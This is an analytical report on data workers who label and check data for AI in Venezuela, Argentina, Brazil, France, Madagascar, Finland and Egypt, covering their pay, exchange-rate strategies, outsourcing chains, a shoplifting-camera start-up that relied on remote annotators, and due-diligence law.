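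Many workers then moved their money to a wallet with lower fees, such as Binance, where they could also hold cryptocurrencies. Some local shops accepted digital dollars, but many did not, so workers eventually had to sell their digital dollars to a broker for bolivars. Instagram accounts published the exchange rate twice a day.

These services also require proof of identity, which not everyone has. Andrés, who had no passport, received his pay through a wallet in his cousin's name. The cousin, a health worker, had received a government subsidy through AirTM during the pandemic, which gave the whole family access to a verified account.

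The system had advantages. Javier, another of Posada's interviewees, kept all his savings in AirTM or dollar bills because savings in bolivars would have lost their value. But workers also took on risks that an employer or a bank would normally bear. Eduardo put $50, half a month's earnings, into cryptocurrencies. His investment doubled, then fell after a series of posts by Elon Musk in May 2021.

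### Help from family and online groups

Fraud is a constant danger in these exchanges, and workers mostly relied on each other to avoid it. According to Bot Populi's *Platforms and the risk of precarity*, the most effective worker groups in Venezuela formed to help members exchange money safely. Members of these Telegram and WhatsApp groups pay other workers a fee out of their earnings and have to disclose their identity cards and home addresses. In return, they learn which brokers they can trust.

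Other groups help with the tasks themselves. Members translate instructions from English, write guides and warn each other about bad clients. The 18-year-old founder of one group told Casilli and colleagues that he wanted to help newcomers to Microworkers and get help himself. In the Spanish-language survey, Venezuelans were more likely than any other nationality to be in touch with other data workers. Equal Times' *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere*, drawing on the same research project, reports that 41% of Venezuelans had heard about the work from people they knew, compared with 18% across Latin America.

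Venezuelan data workers had impersonal dealings with their clients but close ties with the relatives, neighbours and online acquaintances who helped them keep working. Posada, in *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, argues that this care and support is essential to platform data work because weak regulation leaves workers exposed to the market. Torres Cierpe and Tubaro (2025), in *Uninvited protagonists*, find that these networks also help workers act together, mostly to cope with the platforms' conditions or turn them to their advantage, and less often to resist openly.

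### The 10% quota and an experiment with hourly pay

Having many Venezuelan workers can become a problem for a platform. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro and colleagues report that one platform had temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects. If three quarters of a platform's workers were Venezuelan, as Schmidt found in some cases, this quota would make 27 times as many tasks available to the average worker from elsewhere as to the average Venezuelan.

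The platform wanted a more diverse group of workers and also considered the Venezuelans' work unsatisfactory. Diversity can be a good reason for a limit, since Spanish recordings made mostly by Venezuelans, for example, would be a poor basis for a voice assistant meant for Mexico or Spain. The researchers blame the quality problems on power cuts, slow connections and old computers rather than a lack of skill or effort. This is plausible given how educated the workers were, but the evidence is largely the workers' own accounts, not a comparison of their output.

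The quota made competition among Venezuelans much harsher. Once Venezuelans as a group had used up their share of a project, anyone who had not yet submitted an answer lost out, so people with slow connections suffered most. Some workers wrote scripts to get around the limit. Others used virtual private networks, which can make a computer appear to be in another country, although most platforms ban them. Many believed they were also paid less than Colombians for the same tasks. Tubaro and colleagues saw no similar quota in any other Latin American country.

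From March 2020 to April 2021, another platform, Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks, ran a programme to attract Venezuelans with better conditions: training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro analysed Remotasks' own records of every participant's hours, quality scores, bonuses and payments, and interviewed former participants. This is unusually good evidence, because most studies of platform pay rely on what workers remember.

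The number of participants grew throughout 2020, and many turned a side activity into their main source of income. But a small group did most of the work. Remotasks had unclear criteria for bonuses and sanctions, and it capped paid hours. Participation fell sharply in 2021, partly because conditions had worsened, and the company then closed the programme. An hourly wage made the work more attractive, but the company could still change the terms or end the programme when it wanted.

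### Argentina: a way to save in dollars

Argentina also had high inflation, but few of its data workers lived on their platform earnings. Unemployment was low, at 6.3% in late 2022, but real wages fell by 19.3% between December 2020 and 2023. About half of the Argentine respondents had a job or a business outside the platforms. Among them, data work was the main source of income for only 7% of employees and 28% of the self-employed, according to Tubaro and colleagues.

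The difference between two exchange rates made the work worthwhile. To protect its shrinking reserves, the Argentine government limited how many dollars people could buy at the official rate. Argentines who wanted more turned to parallel markets, where dollars cost far more pesos. One parallel rate, which comes from buying and selling securities, averaged 98% above the official rate in 2022 and was 136% above it in July.

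Suppose the official rate is 100 pesos to the dollar and the parallel rate is 98% higher. A data worker who receives the survey's average of $83 and changes it through a bank gets 8,300 pesos. At the parallel rate, the same $83 is worth about 16,400 pesos, almost twice as much. Workers therefore kept their earnings in digital wallets, dollar accounts or cryptocurrencies for as long as they could, and used informal channels when they needed pesos.

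This explains why more than half of the Argentines saved the money and only a fifth spent it on necessities. It may also explain why they were mostly young men. Argentina's amateur investors, who had become more numerous as inflation rose, are also mostly young men, and they already knew how to use the same financial apps. Someone without that knowledge would have found the work less profitable.

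But data work could hardly replace a job in Argentina. At the parallel rate, the average registered employee earned $614 a month in 2022 and the legal minimum wage was $174. Demand from abroad was also too unpredictable for anyone to count on full-time work. The workers who gained most had a regular job to live on and access to informal currency markets. Data work's appeal to them depended on the gap between exchange rates, so the 2022 findings may not apply when that gap is small.

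### An outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes a very different group of data workers in Argentina. In June 2019, the researchers visited an annotation company in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers, mostly young people from slums and other very poor neighbourhoods. The company practised "impact sourcing", deliberately hiring people from disadvantaged groups and selling their work at low prices.

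These workers had part-time or full-time salaries and benefits. They earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum wage, which left them far below the poverty line in a year of about 54% inflation. At that wage, 160 hours a month comes to $272, more than three times what the platform workers in the later survey earned from data work. But the platform workers usually had other income and could choose their hours, while employees in Buenos Aires complained about fixed shifts and a ban on working from home.

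Tubaro and colleagues describe the company as serving foreign AI producers. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, however, report that when they visited, most of its clients were large local or regional companies, and it had only just started to expand abroad. Its work was then mainly outsourcing within the region.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang wanted to know who decides what a label should be. The client had usually decided in advance. In one project, however, a large local company that was testing several annotation firms sent them camera footage from a petrol station and asked them to count the vehicles and devise their own categories. The annotation team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. They soon had to decide whether a sports utility vehicle was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

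Despite this freedom, the team tried to work out what the client would have wanted. Nati, who checked quality, said they imagined themselves in the client's position. Annotators took difficult cases to a team leader, who passed them to the quality department and, if necessary, to the client. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it and she concluded that she had been wrong.

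Miceli and Posada compared the three platforms in Venezuela with what appears to be the same company, to which they gave the pseudonym Alamo. They analysed 210 sets of task instructions and interviewed 55 people, including managers and clients. Alamo had worked for its most important client, a large e-commerce corporation, for four years. The client spent time and money on training, and its staff wrote the instructions with Alamo's managers, who could then answer workers' questions.

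These embedded ties also let the client ask for more sensitive material. To train a system that detects forged identity documents, the client had Alamo's workers photograph their own documents and those of relatives, then produce altered copies with a different name, address or picture. The workers signed consent forms, but many were uneasy. A manager had to convince them that the client would not misuse the documents, but could reveal little about the project because the company had signed a confidentiality agreement.

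The Venezuelans had no manager to ask and no way to send comments to the client. Their instructions were often written as if the workers were in the United States. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and the examples of a "mail truck" were all US Postal Service vehicles. In one task, workers had to sort faces into racial groups that made little sense to many Latin Americans. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech, said that clients would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino might well read it that way. If his label differed from the client's, the client marked his work as wrong.

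The client also made the final decisions at Alamo, so the annotations in either arrangement mostly reflect the client's view. A company that hires Latin Americans for their local knowledge may get very little of it if the instructions don't let them use it.

In Argentina alone, researchers found that workers on the Microworkers marketplace were mainly young men who wanted to earn dollars, while those in a firm's office were people from slums earning the minimum wage. Some apparent differences between countries may also come from comparing a marketplace with a firm.

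### Brazil: extra income for mothers and informal workers

Brazil had lower inflation and a more stable currency than Argentina or Venezuela, so the dollar mattered less. Tubaro and colleagues argue that this made data work unattractive to better-off Brazilians. It appealed to people who had a computer and some education but no adequate job. Almost 40% of the respondents were unemployed, economically inactive or in informal work, which lacks the legal protections of regular employment.

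Viana Braz and colleagues give the most detailed results. The Brazilians spent about 15.5 hours a week on data work and earned an average of $1.80 an hour, well below the ILO's worldwide average for such platforms. Average income from all sources was 1,866 reais a month, less than one and a half times the minimum wage. It is unclear whether this was the workers' own income, as Viana Braz and colleagues present it, or household income, as Tubaro and colleagues call the equivalent sum in dollars. The second reading would make these families considerably poorer.

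The figure for dependence on the platforms has a similar problem. About 34% of people depended on them, but one paper describes data work as these people's main source of income and the other as their only source. In both papers, dependence was higher among women (nearly 39%) than among men (24%).

Women's responsibilities at home help explain why so many of them did this work. Almost 63% of the women had children in their care, compared with 45% of the men. Women spent 13 hours and 48 minutes a week on housework and care, while men spent 8 hours and 37 minutes. Women logged on more often, typically in the afternoon, and fitted tasks between other duties, while men more often worked in the evening. Women earned slightly more from the platforms, partly because they looked for tasks more often.

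Izabela, one of the interviewees, was a 29-year-old single mother who had moved across the country for a master's degree at a prestigious university. Her scholarship did not cover her expenses, so she transcribed recordings every night. Others worked at night because clients in distant time zones posted new tasks then. About 28% of the respondents worked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m., and 9% between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m.

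Nearly 70% of the Brazilians knew nobody else who worked on the platforms, and only 22% belonged to an online group about the work, in sharp contrast to the Venezuelans. One worker, Cláudia, sent several emails after a platform suddenly removed her from a project during the pandemic, but received no answer. She told the researchers that she then had a breakdown and needed psychiatric treatment.

Some tasks were merely odd. Helena, 54, spent two days moving her dog's faeces around the house and taking more than 250 photographs of them, for a few cents each, to help train robot vacuum cleaners to avoid such obstacles. Content moderation was much harder. Lucas, 23, checked Facebook advertisements for blood, weapons and abuse, and knew a woman who had needed treatment after similar work. The confidentiality agreement of the platform OneForma required workers to accept that they might see adult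 material and to give up any claims arising from it.

Ruba, who made the video *Artificial AI made in Brazil* for the Data Workers' Inquiry, also contrasts strict control of time and quality, unclear rules and low pay with the promise of easy work without a boss. These accounts show that work from home is not necessarily flexible, but not how common such experiences are.

### Click farms

Brazilian researchers have paid particular attention to click farms, which sell followers, likes and comments to customers who want to look more successful on Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or Spotify. The farms pay people small sums to follow, like and comment, sometimes through several accounts. Tubaro and colleagues credit Grohmann and other researchers in Brazil with showing how widespread this business is and how closely it resembles the country's older forms of informal work. Venezuelans with poor internet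 connections often did such work too, because the tasks take little time or computing power.

It is debatable whether click farming is data work for AI. Tubaro and colleagues argue that it is, because search and recommendation systems learn from clicks, including fake ones. But the buyer of a thousand likes wants to deceive such a system, not improve it, and the company that runs the system does not want fake likes. Click farming does affect AI, but only by accident, unlike labelling pictures for a company that ordered the labels.

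Brazil's role in AI production appears larger or smaller depending on how broadly AI work is defined. Viana Braz counted 54 platforms for small online tasks in the country, and 29 of them offered tasks in which people made, labelled or checked data for machine learning. The other 25 count only under a much broader definition. The same uncertainty applies to the three-country survey, since Microworkers offers both data tasks and paid likes and reviews, and some respondents may have earned much of their money from the likes and reviews.

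For many of the Brazilian respondents, labelling data was one of several ways to earn a little extra online. More than half had also tried online selling, gambling or sports betting to make money. Workers who moved between these activities had no particular reason to care whether a task helped to build an AI system.

### Evidence from 2025

For *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America between May and August 2025. Mushro, who is affiliated with a university and the annotation company Sapien AI, recruited them through Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics and informal WhatsApp and Signal groups in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. The title refers to three pressures on women: unpaid care, insecure income and unpredictable platform work.

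Of the respondents, 68.8% were women, 71.4% had two or more jobs, and half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The first two figures are not possible shares of 30 people, so some respondents must have left questions unanswered. The high share of women reflects how Mushro found respondents. Almost everyone who came through Mechanical Turk and Qualtrics was a man, so the women must have come mainly from the informal groups. The survey is therefore not evidence that women have become the majority in countries where Tubaro and colleagues found mostly men.

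The women complained most often about low pay and the lack of benefits, followed by irregular work. María, a mother of two in Caracas who also looked after her own mother, started at 4 a.m. in the hope of getting a task on Remotasks, because other people might have taken them all if she logged on even 15 minutes late. Several women reported no discrimination on the platforms, but Mushro argues that inequality can arise earlier, when care duties leave women with few other ways to earn money.

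Mushro attributes the appeal of the work in Venezuela to a minimum wage of $2.40 an hour. That figure is hard to reconcile with the minimum of under $20 a month that Posada reports for 2021, and a wage that high would make captcha solving and many other tasks unattractive. Posada's figure fits the other evidence on Venezuelan wages much better.

Latin American workers may also earn less than Spaniards for the same work because of the variety of Spanish they speak. According to Mushro, clients prefer European Spanish, and recordings from Spain can pay more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America.

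Simple tasks may also be getting scarcer. Mushro believes that AI companies now want less basic labelling and more work from specialists, and cites job cuts at Scale AI and complaints on the Spanish-language message board of its subsidiary Outlier. One worker there asked whether anyone knew of an active project, because everything seemed to have stopped. These messages are too few to measure demand across the region from, but the Venezuelans in the earlier survey would be especially exposed to a decline in simple tasks because three quarters of them relied mainly on data work for their income.

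## France and Madagascar: a supply chain in French

French companies buy data work in France and in former French colonies, especially Madagascar, where many educated young people speak French but few find well-paid jobs. A French start-up that wants to train annotators and discuss unclear cases in French has fewer countries to choose from than the clients of an international platform, who can hire almost anyone with a computer.

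Tubaro and colleagues began their research in France in 2018. They soon learned that many French technology companies also looked for workers in poorer French-speaking countries, so they extended the study to Madagascar in 2020. In The Conversation, team members Clément Le Ludec and Maxime Cornet describe interviews with 30 founders and employees of 22 Parisian AI companies. Most of the data work went to contractors in Madagascar.

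### Data workers on a French platform

In France, the researchers surveyed people on FouleFactory, a Paris-based platform later renamed Yappers. It had started as a French equivalent of Mechanical Turk and then moved towards managed projects. Casilli and colleagues report 909 questionnaires and 90 interviews, while Tubaro and colleagues report 908 and 92. Most interviews were with workers, and the rest were with managers, clients and others in the industry.

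The workers typically recorded their voices, removed personal details from CVs and tagged objects in images. Most were women, and many had children. Almost two thirds were between 25 and 44, making the group older than the data workers in Venezuela, Brazil and Madagascar. Two in five had a university degree.

Over two thirds of the workers used data work to supplement other income, usually from a salaried job. More than one in five lived below the poverty line. Unemployed and economically inactive people also made up a larger share of the workers than of the French population. Many of the workers were mothers whose wages did not support a family, although the platforms advertise the tasks as a fun way for technology enthusiasts to earn a little extra.

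Women were more likely than men to have jobs outside the platform that were part-time and paid too little, so they needed to do more data work. But they also did more childcare, which left them less time to search for the best tasks. They were less likely to have studied science or technology, or to know someone in the industry who could advise them, so they had less chance of moving on to a better job in the industry.

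French data workers were the most isolated of those in the four countries that Casilli and colleagues compared. Nearly all worked from home, often without any contact with other workers, clients or intermediaries. Tubaro and colleagues attribute this partly to pay, which was so low and irregular by French standards that few people worked full-time and most saw little reason to spend time learning, helping others or organising. Spain was similar, except that slightly more people did data work full-time between jobs.

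France's better infrastructure probably also contributed to workers' isolation. Venezuelan workers needed each other's help with power cuts, old computers and currency brokers, whereas 93% of French households had internet access in 2021 and workers could manage alone. For many French workers, isolation may only have been a sign that the work was a minor part of their lives, though this is less likely for the fifth who lived in poverty.

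The survey predates ChatGPT by several years and covered a single platform that admitted only residents of France. It describes the people who did data work in France but cannot show how much French-language work went to other countries.

### Language tasks at home and abroad

Casilli and colleagues attribute this French workforce to tasks that require knowledge of the local language and culture. A voice assistant for French homes, for example, needs recordings of people who speak the way its users do. Someone who anonymises French CVs has to notice that the name of a village school may identify a person almost as well as a surname.

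Many French speakers live outside France. About 26% of people in Madagascar speak French, often as a second language. They can transcribe a French newspaper or learn to recognise the dishes in a French canteen, but they can't provide speech in a Marseille accent. Much French-language work can therefore move to a poorer country, and only tasks that need local speech or knowledge have to stay in France.

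Finnish companies do not have this option, because hardly anyone in a low-wage country speaks Finnish. Vainu, a Helsinki start-up that sells information about companies to sales teams, needed people to label names in Finnish texts so that its software could learn, for instance, whether "Nokia" meant a municipality, a company or a mobile phone. Vainu already used Mechanical Turk, but too few Finnish speakers worked there, partly because Finland's social benefits made its low pay unattractive. Machine translation into English produced too many errors. Interns had done some of the labelling, but Vainu wanted workers available whenever its software encountered something new.

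In 2019 Vainu found workers in Finnish prisons. Over 15 months, a few dozen inmates of two closed prisons, in Helsinki and Turku, used special laptops to highlight each type of name in its own colour. Vainu's managers were surprised that the results were better than they usually got from Mechanical Turk. A second company, Metroc, which sells data about construction projects, later signed an agreement for 12 workstations in four prisons, according to the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*. Euronews (2024) reported that by September 2024 this kind of work had been going on for about two years. Inmates receive the prison service's usual allowance for prison work, and an article from McMaster University gives the pay as €1.54 an hour.

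A researcher at Human Rights Watch worried that companies might next give prisoners traumatic material to label. Lehtiniemi, who has studied the project, replies in *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?* that prison rules would prevent this, because technology companies cannot change a Finnish prison to suit themselves. Lehtiniemi still recommends monitoring the project closely. The reply is convincing for Finland, where the law treats loss of liberty as the whole punishment and aims to keep prison life close to life outside, but it offers little reassurance about countries that protect prisoners less.

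In France and Finland, companies that needed local speakers found people with few better ways to earn money. Casilli and colleagues see the same pattern in all four countries they studied, although the source of the workers' disadvantage differs.

### A voice assistant and six countries

A task that requires a French speaker in France can pass through companies in many other countries. One voice-assistant job linked an American technology company to a worker in France through companies in China, Japan, Spain and Italy. Language explains only why the worker was in France. The companies in between provided recruitment, management and a place to advertise, which they could do from almost anywhere.

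Tubaro and colleagues suggest that AI producers use such chains to limit their liability and have a workforce that is both stable and flexible. The intermediaries train, monitor and support the workers, which a marketplace usually doesn't do, but don't formally employ them.

Each extra company also needs to earn something. Suppose the American company pays *P* dollars for an hour of checking, and *k* intermediaries each keep a share *m* of what they receive. The worker then gets *P × (1 − m)^k*. If *P* is $20 and the Chinese, Spanish and Italian companies each keep 20%, the worker gets $10.24. These numbers are invented, but they show that a long chain can nearly halve a worker's pay even if no company takes a large share.

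A chain like this also makes it hard to complain. If the instructions are wrong, the Italian manager may not be able to correct them, and a worker who isn't paid as agreed may not know which company owes the money or which country's courts to go to. But this was one worker's job, and nobody knows how many others involve as many intermediaries.

### Small firms in Antananarivo

Madagascar was selling office services to France before AI companies needed annotation. In 1989 the government created tax-free zones for the textile industry, and in the early 1990s French businesses, including some in digital publishing, began opening branches on the island. Call centres, remote sales and data entry followed. By 2018 Madagascar exported $73 million of computing services a year, the second-highest figure in French-speaking Africa. The Conversation reports that 26 of the 48 companies selling digital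 services from the tax-free zones are French-owned and only nine are Malagasy-owned.

This history helps explain why so much work went to Madagascar when people in many other poor countries also speak French. The companies were already there, with tax exemptions and business contacts, and they added annotation to the services they sold. Workers had learned French at school, online or in classes at the Institut français, the French cultural institute.

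According to Casilli and colleagues, the information on the workforce comes from 147 interviews with workers and managers at ten companies and from 296 questionnaires. Tubaro and colleagues give different totals of 215 interviews, 180 of them with workers, and 294 questionnaires. They also observed work at four companies in Antananarivo, the capital.

| | France | Madagascar |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 909 | 296 |
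| Usual workplace | Home | Office of a small company |
| Women | Majority | About 32% |
| Age | Almost two thirds aged 25 to 44 | 87% under 34 |
| Education | Two in five with a university degree | Three quarters with at least some higher education |
| Role of data work | Extra income for over two thirds | Usually a full-time job |

The table compares a platform in France with a group of companies in Madagascar. A French outsourcing firm might also have had young, full-time staff, so these differences are not all due to the country.

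People in Madagascar rarely do data work from home because internet connections are expensive. A company can share one connection and a set of computers among many workers. It can also take on the larger, longer or more confidential projects that French clients prefer to give to a team they know. Tasks include entering data for online shops, transcribing newspaper articles and updating maps for military use.

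Some tasks still come through international platforms, where people with high ratings accept them and pass them on to relatives and friends, who work in a living room or a cybercafe. Formal companies also subcontract to informal ones when they are short of workers. A client could therefore have a contract with a registered company in Antananarivo while someone without a contract does part of the job.

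Most workers in the survey earned between €96 and €126 a month. For a 40-hour week, or about 173 hours a month, that is €0.55 to €0.73 an hour, less than half of what Finnish prisoners receive. *The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) gives a wider range of $0.41 to $1.70 an hour, from ordinary annotators to managers. Prices are much lower in Madagascar than in Finland, and prisoners pay no rent, but the Malagasy workers too complained that they could not save or support a family in the capital on their wages.

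Around half of their pay is a performance bonus. A worker on €110 a month would be certain of only about €55, and would take home about €82.50 after earning half of the possible bonus. The pay is therefore much less stable than an employment contract suggests. Tubaro and colleagues describe it as relatively stable, which is fair in comparison with a marketplace, where income can fall to nothing.

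Accounts differ on how secure the contracts are. The Conversation describes workers in formal companies as generally permanent, while Tubaro and colleagues report that contracts are often short-term because foreign demand fluctuates. Job security may vary between companies. Pay often arrives late and has not kept up with inflation. Many workers don't know their rights, and trade unions are weak.

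Despite these problems, formal employment has advantages. Workers have a computer, an internet connection, colleagues to ask for help and some social protection, and they earn more than people in informal companies. Conditions at the bottom of the chain can be much worse. Casilli told a Spanish government committee that some Malagasy data workers received sugar, rice or beans instead of money, but he did not say how many (Spain Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, *Hearing Report*, 2025).

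Many workers are recent graduates who see the job as a first step into the formal economy, but few advance. They can often move sideways, for instance from annotation to content moderation, but French clients keep tight control of the work and leave few middle-management posts to local people. According to The Conversation, foreigners hold most of these posts, either as client employees in France or as expatriates in Antananarivo. Team supervisors are usually Malagasy and earn eight to ten times as much as the annotators. This ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate of $1.70 an hour for managers, so the two figures may refer to different jobs.

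Control over these posts also affects which services Malagasy companies can sell. A company whose staff deal with customers, plan projects and write instructions might eventually sell more valuable services. If the client's own people do all this, the company has little to offer except cheap annotation. Tubaro and colleagues think large contracts give the companies a minimum of bargaining power. But one company, with about 100 employees, worked mainly for two French clients, and losing either would have been a disaster.

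Contractors still sell this model as a better alternative to platforms. Innovatiana, which is building a team of annotators in Madagascar, rejects crowdsourcing and promises fair and lasting jobs. It also lets clients pay per task without a subscription. This makes lasting jobs hard to guarantee, because clients can stop ordering at any time, and the company then has to pay idle staff or send them home.

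### Canteen trays and shop cameras

Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli traced two French AI products, whose companies they gave pseudonyms, back to the annotators in Madagascar who worked on them. In 2021 they held 34 remote interviews, 26 with data workers and eight with employees of French start-ups. One of the start-ups put the researchers in touch with its contractor, and an unnamed French start-up helped pay the interviewees, so the workers may have been cautious about criticising their clients.

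The first product was a canteen checkout terminal designed by Automatik, a start-up in Paris. It photographs a tray, recognises the dishes and calculates the price. Before the software could do this, workers in Madagascar had to outline the food in thousands of pictures and label each item. Automatik wrote a guide and explained it to the team leaders, who trained the annotators. When the annotators had questions, they asked the leaders, who passed them on to Automatik over Slack. Automatik revised the guide in response, and the annotators corrected their earlier labels.

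Annotation continued after the terminal was in use, because canteens kept introducing new dishes and plates. Customers also put their phones on the trays, and Automatik asked the annotators to mark the phones so that it could blur them. Some annotators came to specialise in starters or main courses. When the software still could not identify a dish with certainty, it offered the customer a choice of three, so customers were checking its results without pay.

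Automatik's managers had considered Mechanical Turk but rejected it because of poor quality. They wanted people who would get to know the task, and the company depended on that experience but paid little for it. The chief executive described the Malagasy workers as "almost-employees" but also called annotation a low-value task. Le Ludec and colleagues put annotation at 1% to 5% of the cost of an AI project.

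The second start-up, AIView, sold software that was supposed to detect shoplifting. It connected to a shop's existing cameras and sent an alert to an employee's phone when it classified a gesture as suspicious. In 2022 AIView had about 50 employees and advertised that more than 100 shops in France, Belgium, the United Kingdom and Australia used its product. It also relied on four annotation companies, three of them in Madagascar.

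Annotators first learned to distinguish theft from ordinary behaviour. They then received clips six to eight seconds long and had less than a minute to decide whether each showed a theft, something suspicious or nothing of interest. If a child broke a bottle, for example, an annotator could mark the clip as suspicious, and a shop employee in France would receive an alert. The annotators' shifts covered nights and weekends.

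Le Ludec and colleagues concluded from the deadlines and shifts that the annotators were watching nearly live video and detecting thefts themselves. The annotators were in effect remote security guards, a clear case of impersonation. The researchers suspect that the software only found human figures and could not interpret what people were doing, but they did not inspect it, so its exact contribution is uncertain. Still, several workers described the live alerts, and a system that needs a person in Antananarivo to recognise the theft is not automatic in the way customers would expect.

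The annotators also labelled recordings stored on a server and checked each other's labels. AIView may therefore have been building the automatic system it was already selling, with people doing the work until the software was good enough. Even if so, the advertising was dishonest. Shoppers, and shops that believed the advertising, had no reason to think that people in Madagascar were watching.

The alerts could also be a burden for staff. One supermarket manager reported one alert a minute on the first floor and one every 30 seconds on the ground floor, or about 180 an hour in total. The manager asked AIView to stop reporting shopping bags because they set off too many alerts. Cashiers were eventually supposed to deal with the alerts in addition to their usual work.

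French was useful for training the annotators and discussing unclear gestures, but they did not need it to recognise a theft in a silent clip. AIView's fourth contractor was in Indonesia, where few people speak French. Language and old business links make Madagascar the convenient choice for a French company, but the company can still hire contractors elsewhere.

AI cameras have since become common in French shops. Euronews (2026) reports that one supplier has equipped 2,000 to 3,000 shops, although the French data protection authority, the CNIL, considers commercial use of the cameras illegal without a specific law. The supplier says it follows European data protection rules. The dispute is about what software may do with pictures of shoppers and does not involve remote workers.

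### Making AI producers responsible for their suppliers

Tubaro and colleagues argue that reclassifying platform workers as employees is not enough, and the Malagasy findings support this. The staff of Malagasy companies are already employees and still earn less than a euro an hour.

The argument is persuasive for Madagascar, but it does not show that employment status is unimportant, since formal workers there have better pay and protection than informal ones. In France, where over two thirds of the platform workers had other income, reclassification might bring some of them a minimum wage and sick pay, or it might lead clients to offer fewer tasks. The French and Malagasy studies did not test this. Tubaro and colleagues themselves want labour law changes as one part of a mix of policies.

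Since 2017, French law has required large companies to carry out due diligence, which means looking for abuses of workers' rights among their suppliers and acting on them. The law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and regular suppliers.

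The European Union (EU) adopted a similar directive in 2024 but has since cut it back. It originally covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The Omnibus I amendment, in force since March 18, 2026, raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The directive also covers non-EU companies with a turnover of €1.5 billion within the EU, which would include the largest American technology companies.

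Companies also do not have to comply until July 2029, according to To Vima. Member states have until July 26, 2028 to write the changes into national law (Latham & Watkins, *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, 2026). The French government joined the campaign for weaker rules, although France's own law had been a model for the directive. France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2025), publicly expressed concern about the government's role. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the amendment a massive rollback, but still considers the remaining directive a landmark because it requires very large companies to examine their worldwide chain of activities.

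Neither law would apply directly to Automatik or AIView, which had fewer than 100 employees each. Tubaro and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested adapting such laws to small AI start-ups. The EU has instead exempted more companies.

The laws could still reach the start-ups through their customers. The catering group that tried Automatik's terminal had more than 13,000 employees, and some supermarket chains are larger. If such a customer falls under the French or EU rules, it may have to consider the people who work for its software supplier. The American company behind the voice assistant could likewise have to consider the Spanish and Italian contractors as well as the Chinese platform.

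But a company first has to know that these workers exist. According to a European Parliament summary, under the amended directive a company begins by using only reasonably available information to identify where harm is most likely and most serious, then examines the most important risks more closely. It may request information from a direct business partner only when necessary, and from one with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get the information another way.

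People know that shirts and phones are made in factories, but a supermarket that believes its cameras detect thieves automatically has no obvious reason to ask who is watching the video. Concealed data work may therefore never appear on the list of risks. If the supermarket did ask, the limit on requests to small suppliers would probably not stop it, since few others could provide the answer. GIZ still describes the supply chains of data work as fragmented and opaque.

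Finding the workers might not raise their wages. A duty to respect labour law would help people who are paid late or in food, but €96 a month can be a legal wage in Madagascar. The effect on wages would depend largely on whether due diligence also required a living wage. A company could also move its orders to another country, and the Malagasy workers would lose that work.

AI producers could probably afford to pay annotators more. If annotation makes up 1% to 5% of a project's cost, as Le Ludec and colleagues report, doubling spending on it would raise the total by only 1% to 5%. Their study covers only two start-ups, and the share may be larger elsewhere. But at Automatik, at least, the annotators' low wages probably had little to do with an inability to pay.

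Casilli also thinks due diligence is not enough on its own. At the Spanish hearing, he discussed it alongside union organising, legal action, voluntary standards and worker-owned platforms. He also mentioned a proposal to require companies to publish how many people work on their AI systems, what they do and under what conditions. This would address the weakness in the camera case, because a supermarket could see that its "automatic" system relied on workers in Antananarivo before deciding whether to investigate their working conditions.

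## Egypt: Arabic-speaking workers on international platforms

Most of the data workers studied in Madagascar were employees of small firms. Egypt has such firms too, but researchers know more about Egyptians who work from home on international platforms. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, including Casilli and Tubaro, surveyed several hundred of them for DiPLab, a research group on platform labour. The typical respondent was a young man with a scientific or technical degree who spent about 12 hours a week on platforms.

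Earlier research on platforms in Egypt had mostly been about other kinds of work. Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions on platforms, covered domestic work, food delivery, ride-hailing and tutoring in its 2022/23 report on the country.

### The survey

Raymond and colleagues posted an Arabic questionnaire as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024. It had 133 questions and took about half an hour. Of the 948 people who answered at least part of it, 639 finished. The researchers also read workers' groups on WhatsApp, Facebook and Telegram, and held online discussions in Arabic with 15 people about professional identity and with 11 people about payments. These "focus groups" had at most four participants each, and one had only a single person.

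| | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 76% | 484 of 636 |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 74% | 468 of 636 |
| Single | 59% | 359 of 610 |
| Science or technical degree | 61% | 409 of 671 |
| Do data work mainly because they need money | 83% | 557 of 668 |
| Work seven days a week | 15% | 106 of 709 |

The totals differ because many people stopped partway or skipped questions. This barely affects the share of men, but it matters for one of the report's main findings, that three in four workers (514 of 683) depend on platforms to pay their bills. A chart later in the report gives the share as 54.2%, which is the same 514 people divided by all 948 respondents, including the 28% who didn't answer. According to the chart, the question was whether workers tried to secure a minimum monthly income on platforms to maintain a decent standard of living. Someone could say yes to that and still pay their bills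 without the platforms.

Raymond and colleagues probably used the wrong total for another result. They report that only 12% of the Egyptians with a formal job besides data work were in high-skilled occupations, far below the 61% that Berg and colleagues found in Asia and the Pacific. They got 12% by dividing 81 people by 666, but only 639 people finished the survey, and only about half of the respondents had another job. Elsewhere they count 370 people with formal jobs. If all 81 were among those 370, the share would be 22%.

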